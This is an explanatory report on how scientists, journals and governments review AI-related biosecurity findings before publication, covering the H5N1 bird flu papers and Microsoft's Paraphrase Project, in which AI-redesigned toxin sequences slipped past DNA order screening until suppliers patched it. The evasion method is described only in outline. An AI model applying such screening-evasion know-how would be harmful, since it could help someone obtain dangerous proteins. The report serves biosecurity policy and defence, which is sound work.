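# Government and expert review of AI-related biosecurity findings before publication

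## What is pre-publication review, and why does AI make it harder?

Pre-publication review is an assessment, before release, of whether a paper, dataset, model or piece of code could help someone cause harm. In biology, it is needed when a result would help people who defend against disease or bioterrorism but would also help someone who wanted to start an outbreak. Withholding the result entirely would keep it from the defenders too, and other scientists could not check whether it is right. The research team can instead release part of it, for example by leaving a method out of the paper, or restrict access, for example by giving a dataset only to vetted applicants. In the review, the team and the people it consults decide what to release, to whom and when.

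AI has brought new kinds of results into this process. The best-documented case is Microsoft's Paraphrase Project. Its researchers found that some AI-redesigned proteins could evade the software that DNA suppliers use to check orders. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared in *Science* in October 2025.

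### Dual use, information hazards and marginal risk

Dual-use research has a beneficial purpose, but someone could also use its results to do harm. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives gene therapy as an example, since some of the knowledge behind it could also help someone engineer a pathogen. Much of biology is dual-use in this loose sense, so an editor or a university cannot decide what to do with a particular manuscript from the label alone.

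An information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. The accuracy that makes a finding worth publishing also makes it useful to an attacker. Even a finding that contains no instructions can cause harm by pointing people towards an idea they might otherwise have overlooked, which Bostrom called an attention hazard. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is an example. It found that people with little training in biology could match or beat experts on some computer-based tasks when a chatbot helped them, and it acknowledged that announcing this carried a risk. The paper reported aggregate results without operational detail, and argued that the people who build safeguards needed the warning early.

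Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what is already possible with public information. Another paper repeating a dangerous fact that has been in textbooks for decades adds little, but a modest-looking detail may add a lot if it supplies the one missing step. One example is *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents carry out biological tasks. Its developers withheld the prompt for one task, on evading DNA screening, and released the others partly on the grounds that those tasks covered capabilities already in the public literature.

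That kind of argument depends on a baseline of what is already possible, which is hard to establish. Facts scattered across a hundred papers are public, but a document that gathers and sorts them may still save an attacker months. AI makes this harder because the baseline now includes whatever current models can do for a user. A judgement of marginal risk can prove too strict or too lenient a year later. Any model may by then be able to supply a detail that was withheld, or many more people may be able to use a detail that was harmless when few could act on it.

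### What chatbots and biological AI models each produce

A general chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Claude, has learned from text on almost every subject and answers questions in ordinary language. Researchers who study its biological risks usually test what it will explain and how much the explanation helps. In a common design, they give one group a chatbot and another only the internet, then compare how well the groups perform. This comparison comes close to measuring marginal risk directly.

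The results so far are mixed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews several of these studies. OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4, with 100 participants, found at most a mild gain in accuracy over the internet alone, and the gain was not statistically significant. In a later randomised study of 153 people, novices with chatbots from mid-2025 were not significantly better at completing laboratory tasks, though they made modestly more progress on the intermediate steps. On tasks done entirely on a computer, however, novices with a chatbot were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone. The laboratory result may not apply to current models, which are newer than those tested, and critics cited in the review argue that such trials overrate the difficulty of hands-on work.

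A biological AI model is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences. Evo 2, one of the best known, was trained on roughly nine trillion base pairs, the paired letters of DNA, and can generate long new sequences. Research with such models often produces a design, a file describing a protein, gene or whole genome that may never have existed in nature. Researchers have used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and laboratory tests yielded 16 viable viruses. These viruses do not infect people, and the work may lead to new treatments.

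What a reviewer has to examine depends on the kind of AI system studied. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* uses biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink's distinction between hazards of acquiring information and hazards of generating capability. A chatbot that explains a published technique mainly raises the first concern, and the sensitive material in a chatbot study is mostly the questions, the answers and the record of what helped. A model that designs a working protein unlike any known one raises the second, and the sensitive material then includes the sequences, the method and the model itself.

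Designs are also harder to judge because much of this work is in silico research, meaning it is done wholly on computers. A designed molecule may never have been made, in which case nobody knows whether it works. The National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025) records a workshop at which Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said that it is nearly impossible to predict how a design will perform in the laboratory or how a malicious actor might apply it. Building and testing a suspected toxin or pathogen to find out whether it works could create the danger that the review is meant to prevent.

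Chan and colleagues distinguish six achievements that are easily confused: predicting a protein's structure, improving an existing sequence, designing a working protein, writing a genome, building a viable organism and producing a dangerous one. Evidence of one achievement is weak evidence of the next. They know of no published study in which researchers used AI to design a new human pathogen from end to end and then confirmed in the laboratory that it worked.

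The distinction between chatbots and biological models is becoming less clear, though, because developers now connect chatbots to outside software. One system can then plan a project, run a specialised biological model and interpret its output. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Claude, a general model, designed new protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) on its own, and experiments confirmed the designs. Reviewers have to assess the chatbot and its tools together, because the tools can give the system abilities that the chatbot lacks by itself.

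### DNA synthesis, where a design becomes physical

Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology told the same workshop that AI-generated designs are hypotheses on a computer, and that they become a concern as biological agents only when someone physically makes them. Researchers usually do this through DNA synthesis, either by ordering the DNA from a company or by making it on a benchtop machine in the laboratory. ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the US health department's preparedness office, describes both routes and notes that synthesis could allow someone to create or modify pathogens and toxins.

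In DNA synthesis screening, companies check customers and the sequences they order before making the DNA. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains that the company compares the order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer is suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. A large part of screening's appeal is that it works at the same point whether a person, a chatbot or a biological model wrote the sequence. But many screening systems rely heavily on resemblance to known hazards, and AI models can produce sequences that look quite different from anything in a database while keeping a similar function.

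According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative commentary *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the White House issued a policy on 5 November 2026 requiring recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals.

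A weakness in screening is easier to handle in pre-publication review because somebody can fix it. The researchers can tell the screening companies before they tell the public, a practice known in computer security as coordinated disclosure. A weakness in a chatbot that runs on a company's own servers is similar, because the company can change the chatbot. But once a developer has released a biological model for anyone to download, nobody can repair or recall the copies.

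### What a team can release, and where

The workshop's organisers chose to consider more than journal articles because computational biologists also share many other kinds of work. The table is based on the outputs and outlets that the National Academies describe. It also includes prompts and transcripts because chatbot studies produce them.

| Output | What a recipient gets | Usual outlets |
|---|---|---|
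| Paper or preprint (a paper made public before peer review) | The result, the reasoning and usually the method | Journals, preprint servers |
| Code | The means to rerun or adapt the method | GitHub and similar repositories |
| Model weights (the numbers that a model has learned) | The model itself, to run or retrain without its developer | Hugging Face, developers' websites |
| Access through an API (an online connection to a model) | Outputs from the model, while the developer keeps the weights | The developer's servers |
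| Training data | Material with which to build or retrain a model | Data-sharing portals |
| Designed sequences | The designs, ready to study or order | Supplementary files, data portals |
| Prompts and transcripts | A record of what people asked and how a chatbot replied | Appendices, repositories |
| Talks, blog posts and social media | A summary, sometimes ahead of the paper | Conferences, websites |

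A paper, its model weights and its transcripts can each carry a different hazard. The paper may describe a model in harmless terms while the weights let other people use it for harm. Transcripts are easy to overlook, but readers can learn more from them than from the scores. For example, Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND went back to the transcripts of a 2025 laboratory trial of chatbot help and found that the chatbots had often given wrong advice. That finding is useful for understanding why novices failed.

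Model weights are also hard to review because other people can change them after release. The developers of Evo 2 left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later trained the released model further and recovered a modest part of the missing ability, according to Chan and colleagues. A review that covers only what a model can do at release can therefore miss what it could do after further training.

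Journal review catches only part of this, partly because by the time an editor sees a manuscript, the preprint may have been online for months and the code may have users. Editors also have no say over work that nobody submits to them, and a company can release a model with a blog post and its own technical report. Openly available tools are common. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools and examined 57 advanced ones closely. Of those the surveyors classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open-source.

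Journal practices also encourage release. Sara Del Valle of Los Alamos National Laboratory said at the workshop that most journals require researchers to share their models or code along with their results, and Feilim Mac Gabhann of *PLOS Computational Biology* said that 98 per cent of published studies come with code. Sharing lets other scientists check the work and build on it. Journals allow exceptions for biosecurity, but Valda Vinson of *Science* said that editors handle these one at a time, typically by consulting several experts on borderline cases, and that "we don't really have a good general solution".

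Some proposed remedies would move the assessment earlier. One suggestion at the workshop was to begin expert review before publication if a model can design a novel pathogen with high fidelity. Researchers can also publish a paper but restrict access to the riskier material. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 tests of how AI agents handle biosecurity tasks, has a small sample on GitHub, while access to the full set is restricted. This is a form of managed access, which means releasing sensitive material only to vetted applicants, often in tiers with stricter conditions for riskier material.

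### Who takes part

The World Health Organization treats the risks of biological research as a responsibility that scientists, institutions, funders, publishers, governments and private organisations share, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes. In a pre-publication review the main participants are these:

- The authors usually notice the hazard first, and they decide whom to consult and what to submit.
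- Their institution, whether a university or a company, can run its own review and has to see that staff follow the research rules, among them the US policy on high-risk life-sciences research that Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes.
- The funder can attach conditions to its money, including conditions on how the team shares results.
- Outside experts judge how much a given detail would add to what an attacker could already do.
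- Security officials may know of threats that the authors cannot see, and can alert the agencies that would have to respond.
- The journal decides whether to publish, and can ask the authors to remove or restrict material before it does.

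## How were dangerous biology papers reviewed before AI?

The precedents start with a Cold War dispute that had little to do with biology. In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from American research, and some proposed tighter controls on what scientists could communicate. The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The Academies published the study in 1982 as *Scientific Communication and National Security*.

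The panel found that a great deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open publication accounted for very little of it. Controls would also slow the research on which American military and economic strength depended. The panel therefore preferred "security by accomplishment" to "security by secrecy", meaning that the country should rely on staying ahead. It recommended no restriction at all on university research unless a technology met four conditions together:

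- It was developing rapidly, with little time between the basic science and its application.
- It had direct military uses, or it was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- The Soviet Union would gain a significant military benefit from it in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or any friendly country that could also supply it had equally secure controls.

The last condition anticipates the idea of marginal risk, since secrecy achieves little if someone else will supply the information.

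For the few university projects that met all four conditions but did not warrant classification, the panel proposed pre-publication review. Researchers would send a manuscript to the publisher and the funding agency at the same time. The agency would have 60 days to request changes but could not order them, and the university would keep the right to publish. Cryptographers already had a similar voluntary arrangement with the National Security Agency, which read their manuscripts and negotiated changes, but the panel doubted that this arrangement would work well in other fields. The panel also opposed applying export controls, which require permission before certain technical information goes abroad, to these projects.

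President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, on 21 September 1985. It covers federally funded fundamental research, defined as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Such results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the funding agency must classify the work. The agency must consider classification before it awards a grant and periodically afterwards. The directive forbids any other restriction, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

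The export-control laws are statutes, so under that exception the directive did not rule out applying them to universities, which the panel had wanted to prevent. Soon afterwards, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that the directive and its cover memorandum left the administration a loophole.

Classification is also poorly suited to dangerous results in public health. It bars everyone without authorisation from seeing the result, which could include the foreign laboratories that most need a warning about a virus. And an official who decides whether to classify the research before the grant begins cannot foresee a result that surprises even the researchers.

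### Journal editors and a new advisory board

Biology became the main concern after someone sent anthrax through the US mail in 2001. Gigi Gronvall described what happened next at the National Academies workshop on in silico research. In 2003, journal editors and publishers issued a joint "Statement on Scientific Publication and Security". They accepted that an editor might sometimes have to ask for changes to a paper, or reject it, because the potential harm outweighed the benefit, but they had authority only over their own journals.

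The National Research Council, the Academies' research arm, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* in 2004. The report identified seven kinds of experiment that could lower the barriers to biological weapons, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective or help a pathogen spread. The list gave scientists and officials something more specific to look for than "dual use". The report also led the US government to establish the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), whose outside experts advise federal agencies.

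The board's early advice had little effect. In June 2007 it proposed a framework for overseeing dual-use research, and according to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* it was still waiting for an official response in late 2011. The framework defined dual-use research of concern as research whose results others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or security. Board members later admitted that these efforts had lacked concrete examples, and two papers on bird flu then provided one.

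### The board advises cutting two bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a version that could travel through the air between ferrets, the standard lab animal for studying human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison had done related work. Both had funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

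Accounts differ on who asked the NSABB for its opinion. According to the review article *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the journals' editors did. The board's members wrote that the US government did, though they credited the journals and their peer reviewers with noticing the problem too. The members' account deserves more weight because it is closer to the events. It appears, with the other official statements, in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

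The board unanimously advised the authors and journals to publish the general conclusion, that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, and to leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the work. It also wanted the papers to explain the public health purpose of the research and the safety measures in the laboratories. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, agreed. NIH announced the advice on 20 December 2011 and said it was non-binding.

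In a joint article in *Science* on 31 January 2012, the members called this recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They had judged the possible harm unusually large and thought the basic result alone would give public health officials most of what they needed. They also acknowledged that the recommendation would hinder science, since other laboratories could not replicate an experiment without its methods.

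By then the researchers and other flu scientists had announced, on 20 January 2012, a voluntary 60-day halt to work that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The US agencies that conducted or funded such research said they would observe it. The journals held the papers back. The halt lasted about a year.

### Why nobody could share the missing details

The board's chair made clear that people with a legitimate need should still get the details, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. Health laboratories watching for dangerous changes in wild viruses were the obvious example. NIH had said in its December announcement that the government was working on a way to give such people secure access. The redaction plan depended on such a system, but none existed when the board gave its advice.

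The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting on the problem in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. Its 22 participants included people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under strict security, they read the full and redacted versions of both papers, then discussed how restricted sharing would work. Someone would have to set the criteria for access, choose an organisation to run the scheme, send the material securely to laboratories in many countries and make sure nobody passed it on. National and international laws would complicate the process, and participants also raised the question of liability.

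The group judged that nobody could set up such a system in the short time available. Some participants added that redaction would not hide much, because the researchers had used familiar methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. The second objection is more serious for the board's plan. A better-prepared government could have built an access system in advance, but it would not have protected details that readers could reconstruct from the published part.

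Fairness to other countries was also a difficulty. The virus samples had come through a WHO network for sharing flu viruses, and in 2011 WHO's member states had agreed a framework under which countries that contribute viruses also share in the benefits. WHO warned in December that the H5N1 research must not undermine this agreement. A country that had supplied samples could see an American decision to withhold the findings as a breach of it.

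The participants agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers and that full disclosure would be better for public health. But they wanted publication to wait for a review of the work's safety and security and a plan to explain it to the public. They did not rule out needing a system for restricted sharing of other research in future.

### The reversal of March 2012

The researchers clarified their results at the Geneva meeting and then revised both manuscripts. HHS reconvened the NSABB in closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012. Members read the new versions and questioned the researchers. They also heard from flu experts, journal editors and security specialists, received unpublished data on the virus's spread, and were given a classified briefing.

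NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarification, on the condition that it not include extra information that would help someone make a virus both highly lethal and transmissible through the air between mammals.

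The twelve in the majority thought the altered viruses in Fouchier's paper did not appear to combine high lethality with airborne spread, so the paper would not enable misuse in the near term. The six in the minority thought the viruses appeared to be as lethal as the strain they came from, and that the paper would enable misuse directly. The minority was less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his team had used less virulent strains.

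They also disagreed about the benefits. The majority had seen new evidence that knowing about specific genetic changes could help monitor wild viruses, and feared that withholding this information would damage cooperation with other countries. The minority replied that viruses in nature might change in other ways, and that existing surveillance could not catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. They added that focusing on the laboratory changes might distract people from more important ones.

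In March the board judged different manuscripts with more evidence, so its decision was not simply an admission that the December one had been mistaken. Kawaoka thought that members had come to understand the public health value of his work better, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. The 12 to 6 split shows how hard the underlying judgement is. Eighteen experts had the full papers, the authors in the room and access to intelligence, and still could not agree on whether the central result was dangerous.

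Government officials made the final American decision. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) announced that he and the HHS Secretary agreed with the board and had told the journals so. The statement is dated 19 April 2012 on NIH's page and 20 April in the National Academies reprint. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May. Fouchier's could not appear yet because he worked in the Netherlands, where the government was conducting its own review.

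### The Dutch export licence

Many Dutch officials wanted to block Fouchier's paper outright but had no law designed for that, according to *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, an article on the disarmament website The Trench. They turned to European Union rules on exporting dual-use goods and knowledge, arguing that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export that required a licence. Fouchier objected that his work was fundamental research, which the rules exempt. He at first refused to apply for a licence, then applied under protest. If he had published without one, he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000.

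Government officials met scientists and security experts behind closed doors in The Hague, and four days later the Dutch government granted the licence. Bleker (2012), the state secretary responsible, told parliament of his decision on 27 April in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)*. He wrote that he had taken into account the NSABB's favourable advice and the US government's decision to follow it. The NSABB's advice was not binding even in the United States, but it became one of the grounds for a legally binding Dutch decision. *Science* published the paper in June 2012.

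Erasmus Medical Center went to court to overturn the principle that scientists needed a licence to publish. On 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem ruled for the government, citing international commitments against the spread of weapons. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the ruling meant that similar Dutch studies would also need a licence.

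The Amsterdam appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015 on procedural grounds. Erasmus had applied for a licence and received it, so the appeal court held that the lower court had had no case to decide. The appeal court did not settle whether the H5N1 work counted as fundamental research or whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence. The Trench dates the judgment 15 July, but slides from an August 2015 meeting in Geneva, which the UN disarmament office UNODA (2021) has put online, date it 22 June.

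The requirement stayed in force in practice. In October 2015 the health minister, Edith Schippers, answered parliamentary questions about flu research by saying that the ruling left the export-control system intact and that researchers had to check before publication whether they needed a licence (Ziengs and Schippers, 2015, *Vragen van het lid Ziengs (VVD) aan de Minister van Volksgezondheid*). A scientist who wants a court to rule on the principle would have to sue either after being refused a licence or before applying for one, which could delay publication by years.

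Export law is also poorly suited to scientific communication. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in biosecurity policy, told The Trench that a paper in a Dutch journal would formally need no licence, even though readers abroad could read it online within minutes. Applying for a licence before each conference talk or email would be absurd. Fouchier had already announced his first results in Malta.

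Van der Bruggen and colleagues at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult throughout a project, with members who understood the security and political questions that biologists might miss. The Dutch government rejected the proposal in October 2014, saying that its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The Academy regretted the decision, partly because both offices are part of the government and therefore not independent.

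### What the H5N1 case left unsettled

The NSABB complained in March 2012 that the review had come too late. By the time the board first met on the H5N1 papers, the experiments were over and Fouchier had described his results in public. The board said officials and scientists should identify dual-use problems early in a project, well before a manuscript is ready to publish.

Earlier checks on Fouchier's project covered whether the virus could escape or someone could steal it, but dealt much less with what a reader could do with the paper. Fouchier had sought NIH funding for the project four or five years before the Malta talk, and his laboratory had upgraded its containment to do the work. He had also sat on the advisory board for the Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. Van der Bruggen said nobody had accused him of breaking a rule.

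On 29 March 2012, as the board was meeting, the US government issued a policy intended to move the assessment to an earlier stage of research. It directed federal agencies to review proposals and progress reports for research on 15 listed agents and toxins that might produce any of seven listed effects. The oversight rules that US scientists and institutions now follow began with this policy, though they have changed considerably since. No rule can ensure that early reviewers foresee what an experiment will produce. Fouchier's team did not expect its experiment to succeed as it did, so a reviewer reading the proposal could have underestimated the result too. A list of named agents is also little help with a new design that matches none of them.

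The NSABB could not stop either paper or require changes, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains, and no American law at the time prevented scientists from posting results online. The delay held because the authors and both journals cooperated. Under the 2012 policy, if other measures were not enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or end its funding. Researchers could refuse a redaction request, and ending funding would not stop the publication of a finished manuscript. Classification was legally binding, but it would also have kept the research from most of the health officials the board wanted to reach.

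Board members on both sides of the 12 to 6 vote agreed that the government needed a secure system for sharing research only with legitimate users, now called managed access. The board urged the government to build one quickly because it expected more such papers "in the very near future". Thirteen years later, at the National Academies workshop, Gronvall still described such sharing as ideal but extremely difficult in practice.

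## What happened when AI-redesigned toxins passed DNA order screening?

Microsoft's Paraphrase Project started from a better position than the H5N1 review because its researchers consulted officials before telling the public anything, and the weakness they found was in software that other companies could repair. The first repairs took about two weeks. Deciding what to publish took far longer, and the paper appeared in *Science* two years after the first result.

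### The ricin study of October 2023

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was organising a workshop on AI and biosecurity with three other scientists. He wanted a concrete case to show attendees, he recalled in an October 2025 Microsoft Research podcast. He asked Bruce Wittmann, an applied scientist at the company, whether open-source AI tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that it kept its structure but no longer set off the checks at DNA suppliers.

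The researchers chose ricin, a well-known toxin, and generated thousands of redesigned versions. The project is named after paraphrasing, which changes the words of a sentence but keeps its meaning. Similarly, the researchers wanted to change a protein's sequence while keeping its structure. Structure largely determines what a protein does, so a version with the same structure might still be toxic. They did all of this work on computers. A company can test its screening without making any DNA, by running the sequences through its software as if a customer had ordered them.

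Horvitz then approached two large DNA producers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT). Twist's chief executive referred him to James Diggans, who runs the company's biosecurity programme. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, a feature Microsoft published in October 2025, Horvitz and Wittmann dealt directly with the top leadership of both firms. The redesigned sequences went through the screening undetected. Wittmann later said that this had not really surprised them.

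Accounts differ on how many companies took part in this first test. Horvitz named Twist and IDT on the podcast, and the Microsoft feature names the same two. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper that quotes Horvitz at length, gives the number as four. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on Horvitz's website, also gives four, but for the full study that *Science* published. Most likely, Twist and IDT ran the ricin test, and The Tech's figure belongs to the larger study that followed. Whatever the number, all the accounts agree that screening caught almost none of the ricin variants.

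### What White House officials told the team

Horvitz and Wittmann described the result in a Microsoft technical report, which Horvitz's website dates to 27 October 2023. The workshop was part of a summit that month at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. Attendees included Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates security policy across US agencies. Horvitz told The Tech that McKelvey arrived holding the paper and said, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

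Horvitz had also worked with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and knew people there. He and his colleagues quietly shared the paper with a few trusted contacts, some of them in government, and reached OSTP's biosecurity staff. On the podcast, he said an OSTP biosecurity lead had called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computer security, a zero day is a weakness that defenders do not know about and so have had no time to protect against.

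Horvitz has told the zero-day story in slightly different ways. In *When AI Meets Biology*, his Microsoft blog post for the paper's publication, a small group of workshop attendees acknowledged a zero day. These versions are compatible if the OSTP official was at the workshop, or if more than one person used the phrase. But they all come from Horvitz, two years after the event, and he did not name the official. It is reasonably well established that officials at both offices saw the result early and treated it as serious, but it is less certain who said exactly what.

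McKelvey's remark was advice that the team was free to ignore, and no account mentions an order, a classification decision or a formal government review. The team mostly followed the advice for the next several months. It had a practical reason to, since publishing the result before the companies had repaired their software would have revealed the weakness to attackers.

The informal approach worked partly because Horvitz was a senior executive at one of the world's largest companies and already worked with OSTP. It also helped that one of his co-organisers was David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize the following year. A doctoral student with the same result might not have known whom to call at the White House or been able to reach the chief executive of a DNA company.

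### Applying coordinated disclosure to biology

Horvitz asked Charlie Bell, the executive in charge of Microsoft Security, and Bell's team how they handled zero days. Their advice led him towards the model of a computer emergency response team (CERT), a group of specialists who respond to newly found flaws. They work on a repair with the people responsible for the affected software and keep the details confidential in the meantime.

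The Paraphrase Project included people who understood the threat and people who ran or built the defences. By publication, the work had twelve authors from Microsoft, Twist, IDT, the software developers RTX BBN Technologies and Aclid, the research organisation Battelle, the University of Birmingham, and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva. Some of these organisations compete with each other. The members agreed to keep the work confidential while they built fixes, tested them and passed them to the rest of the industry, and to tell the public only afterwards.

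The group first had to decide whom it could safely tell and how dangerous the information was, questions raised by Jacob Beal, a scientist at RTX BBN. The members reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to reproduce the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be included. Beal saw no point in keeping the information from such people, but no reason to make it easier for others to get.

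This is a judgement of marginal risk, applied to people instead of documents. Telling skilled protein designers how to do something they could work out in an afternoon adds little to their abilities. But it may still give them the idea, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom described. Skill is also no evidence of good intentions, so the rule made sense only because the members already trusted the people they approached.

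The comparison with computer security has limits, some of which the participants pointed out. A software patch usually closes a particular hole, but Diggans said the companies had no concrete set of things to build a detector for, because the same approach could in principle disguise any protein they would normally treat as a risk. The analogy is also imperfect, according to the Microsoft feature, because the team was looking for weaknesses before anyone exploited them, not responding to an attack.

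Biology also lacked the habits and institutions that computer security has built up over decades. Tessa Alexanian, IBBIS's technical lead and a co-author of the paper, warned against overstating how settled those are. Researchers at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference, still complain of being mistreated when they report flaws in devices such as pacemakers. But she thought there was even less agreement about how to handle biological information. She wants IBBIS to help set up a way for AI developers to report a discovery, before publishing it, to the people who need to respond.

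### From a patch for ricin to a test on 72 proteins

Wittmann said on the podcast that the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, an interview with Horvitz, describes ten months of confidential work before the team distributed a fix worldwide. Both timelines can be right. The early patch showed that companies could change their software to catch redesigned ricin, but nobody yet knew whether the patch would catch anything else.

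A tool adjusted to recognise one example may fail on others, a problem that machine-learning researchers call overfitting. To check for it, the team repeated the exercise on 72 proteins. Diggans and Beal led the selection of 62 toxins, most of them subject to export controls or similar restrictions, and 10 viral proteins. The team included the viral proteins to test whether the approach would also work outside toxins.

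The researchers generated more than 75,000 variants, according to *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, a report on the website of the Alabama public radio station WBHM. They could not tell from a sequence whether the protein would work, so they used software to predict each variant's structure and estimate how likely it was to behave like the original. The variants that scored best mattered most, because failing to flag a protein that would never work does no harm. The team then compared how many of the best-scoring variants each screening tool flagged before and after its developers updated it.

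Before the patches, some tools caught a fair number of the likeliest variants, but Wittmann said that in some cases a tool flagged barely any. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, the December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reported that the patched tools detected an average of 97 per cent of these variants and missed about 3 per cent. The final paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), also describes a great improvement in detection.

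The 97 per cent figure is an average over several screening tools, so a given supplier's software may do better or worse. It covers only the variants that computer analysis rated more likely to function, not all 75,000. The team also made those variants with the design tools available at the time. By October 2025 those design tools were two years old, according to Diggans, who wanted someone to repeat the study every six months.

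Suppliers also check the customer, so they may refuse an order even if screening misses the sequence. Diggans told WBHM that Twist had referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, and that the number of people really trying to misuse synthetic DNA may be close to zero. The low count is somewhat reassuring, but it can include only orders that aroused suspicion, so it would leave out a well-disguised toxin ordered by a plausible customer.

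In about July 2024 the team decided that the patches were good enough to share widely. It presented the work to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade body through which DNA suppliers agree on screening practices. The consortium now has more than 40 member companies and organisations in 10 countries. The team told members what the weakness was, how to patch it and where to get updated software. Diggans, who chaired the consortium by the time the paper came out, said members were grateful that the team had kept the weakness quiet until it had a patch.

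Microsoft states that suppliers have adopted the patches globally, but does not say how many. Going through the consortium reached much of the industry at once. A supplier outside it would have had to learn of the problem some other way, perhaps from the preprint five months later. Coordinated disclosure depends on how complete the list of contacts is, and a small DNA company left off that list remains exposed after others have patched their software.

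### Would the redesigned toxins have worked?

The original study could not show whether the redesigned proteins would be toxic, because the team made none of them. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that laboratory tests would be an important reality check but tricky to carry out, because treaties against biological weapons might prohibit them.

Outside experts disagreed about how worried to be. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University called the risk one that society must take seriously now. But he said that getting from an AI-generated sequence to a useful quantity of working toxin is far from simple, and that many of the designs might be impractical to make, a limitation the researchers had acknowledged. Daniel McCluskey of the University of Hertfordshire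 thought the finding was something "to be aware of, but not to be alarmed about", because the researchers had documented the risk and ways to manage it.

Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, worked with Wittmann, Horvitz and Diggans to get some laboratory evidence without making anything dangerous. They redesigned harmless proteins as stand-ins for the toxins, so they could check whether the redesigned proteins still functioned.

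In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (2025), Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues found that the AI tools could produce proteins whose predicted structures closely resembled the original, but that these proteins did not necessarily keep its activity. They concluded that current tools could not yet reliably rewrite a given protein so that it stayed active and escaped screening. Testing the designs also took a lot of time, skill and money.

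In the main study, the team had sorted its variants by predicted structure, but the laboratory work showed that a protein with a good prediction may still not work. The group that the team labelled more likely to function therefore probably contained many designs that would have failed. The danger in 2023 was real but smaller than the number of sequences that passed screening would suggest.

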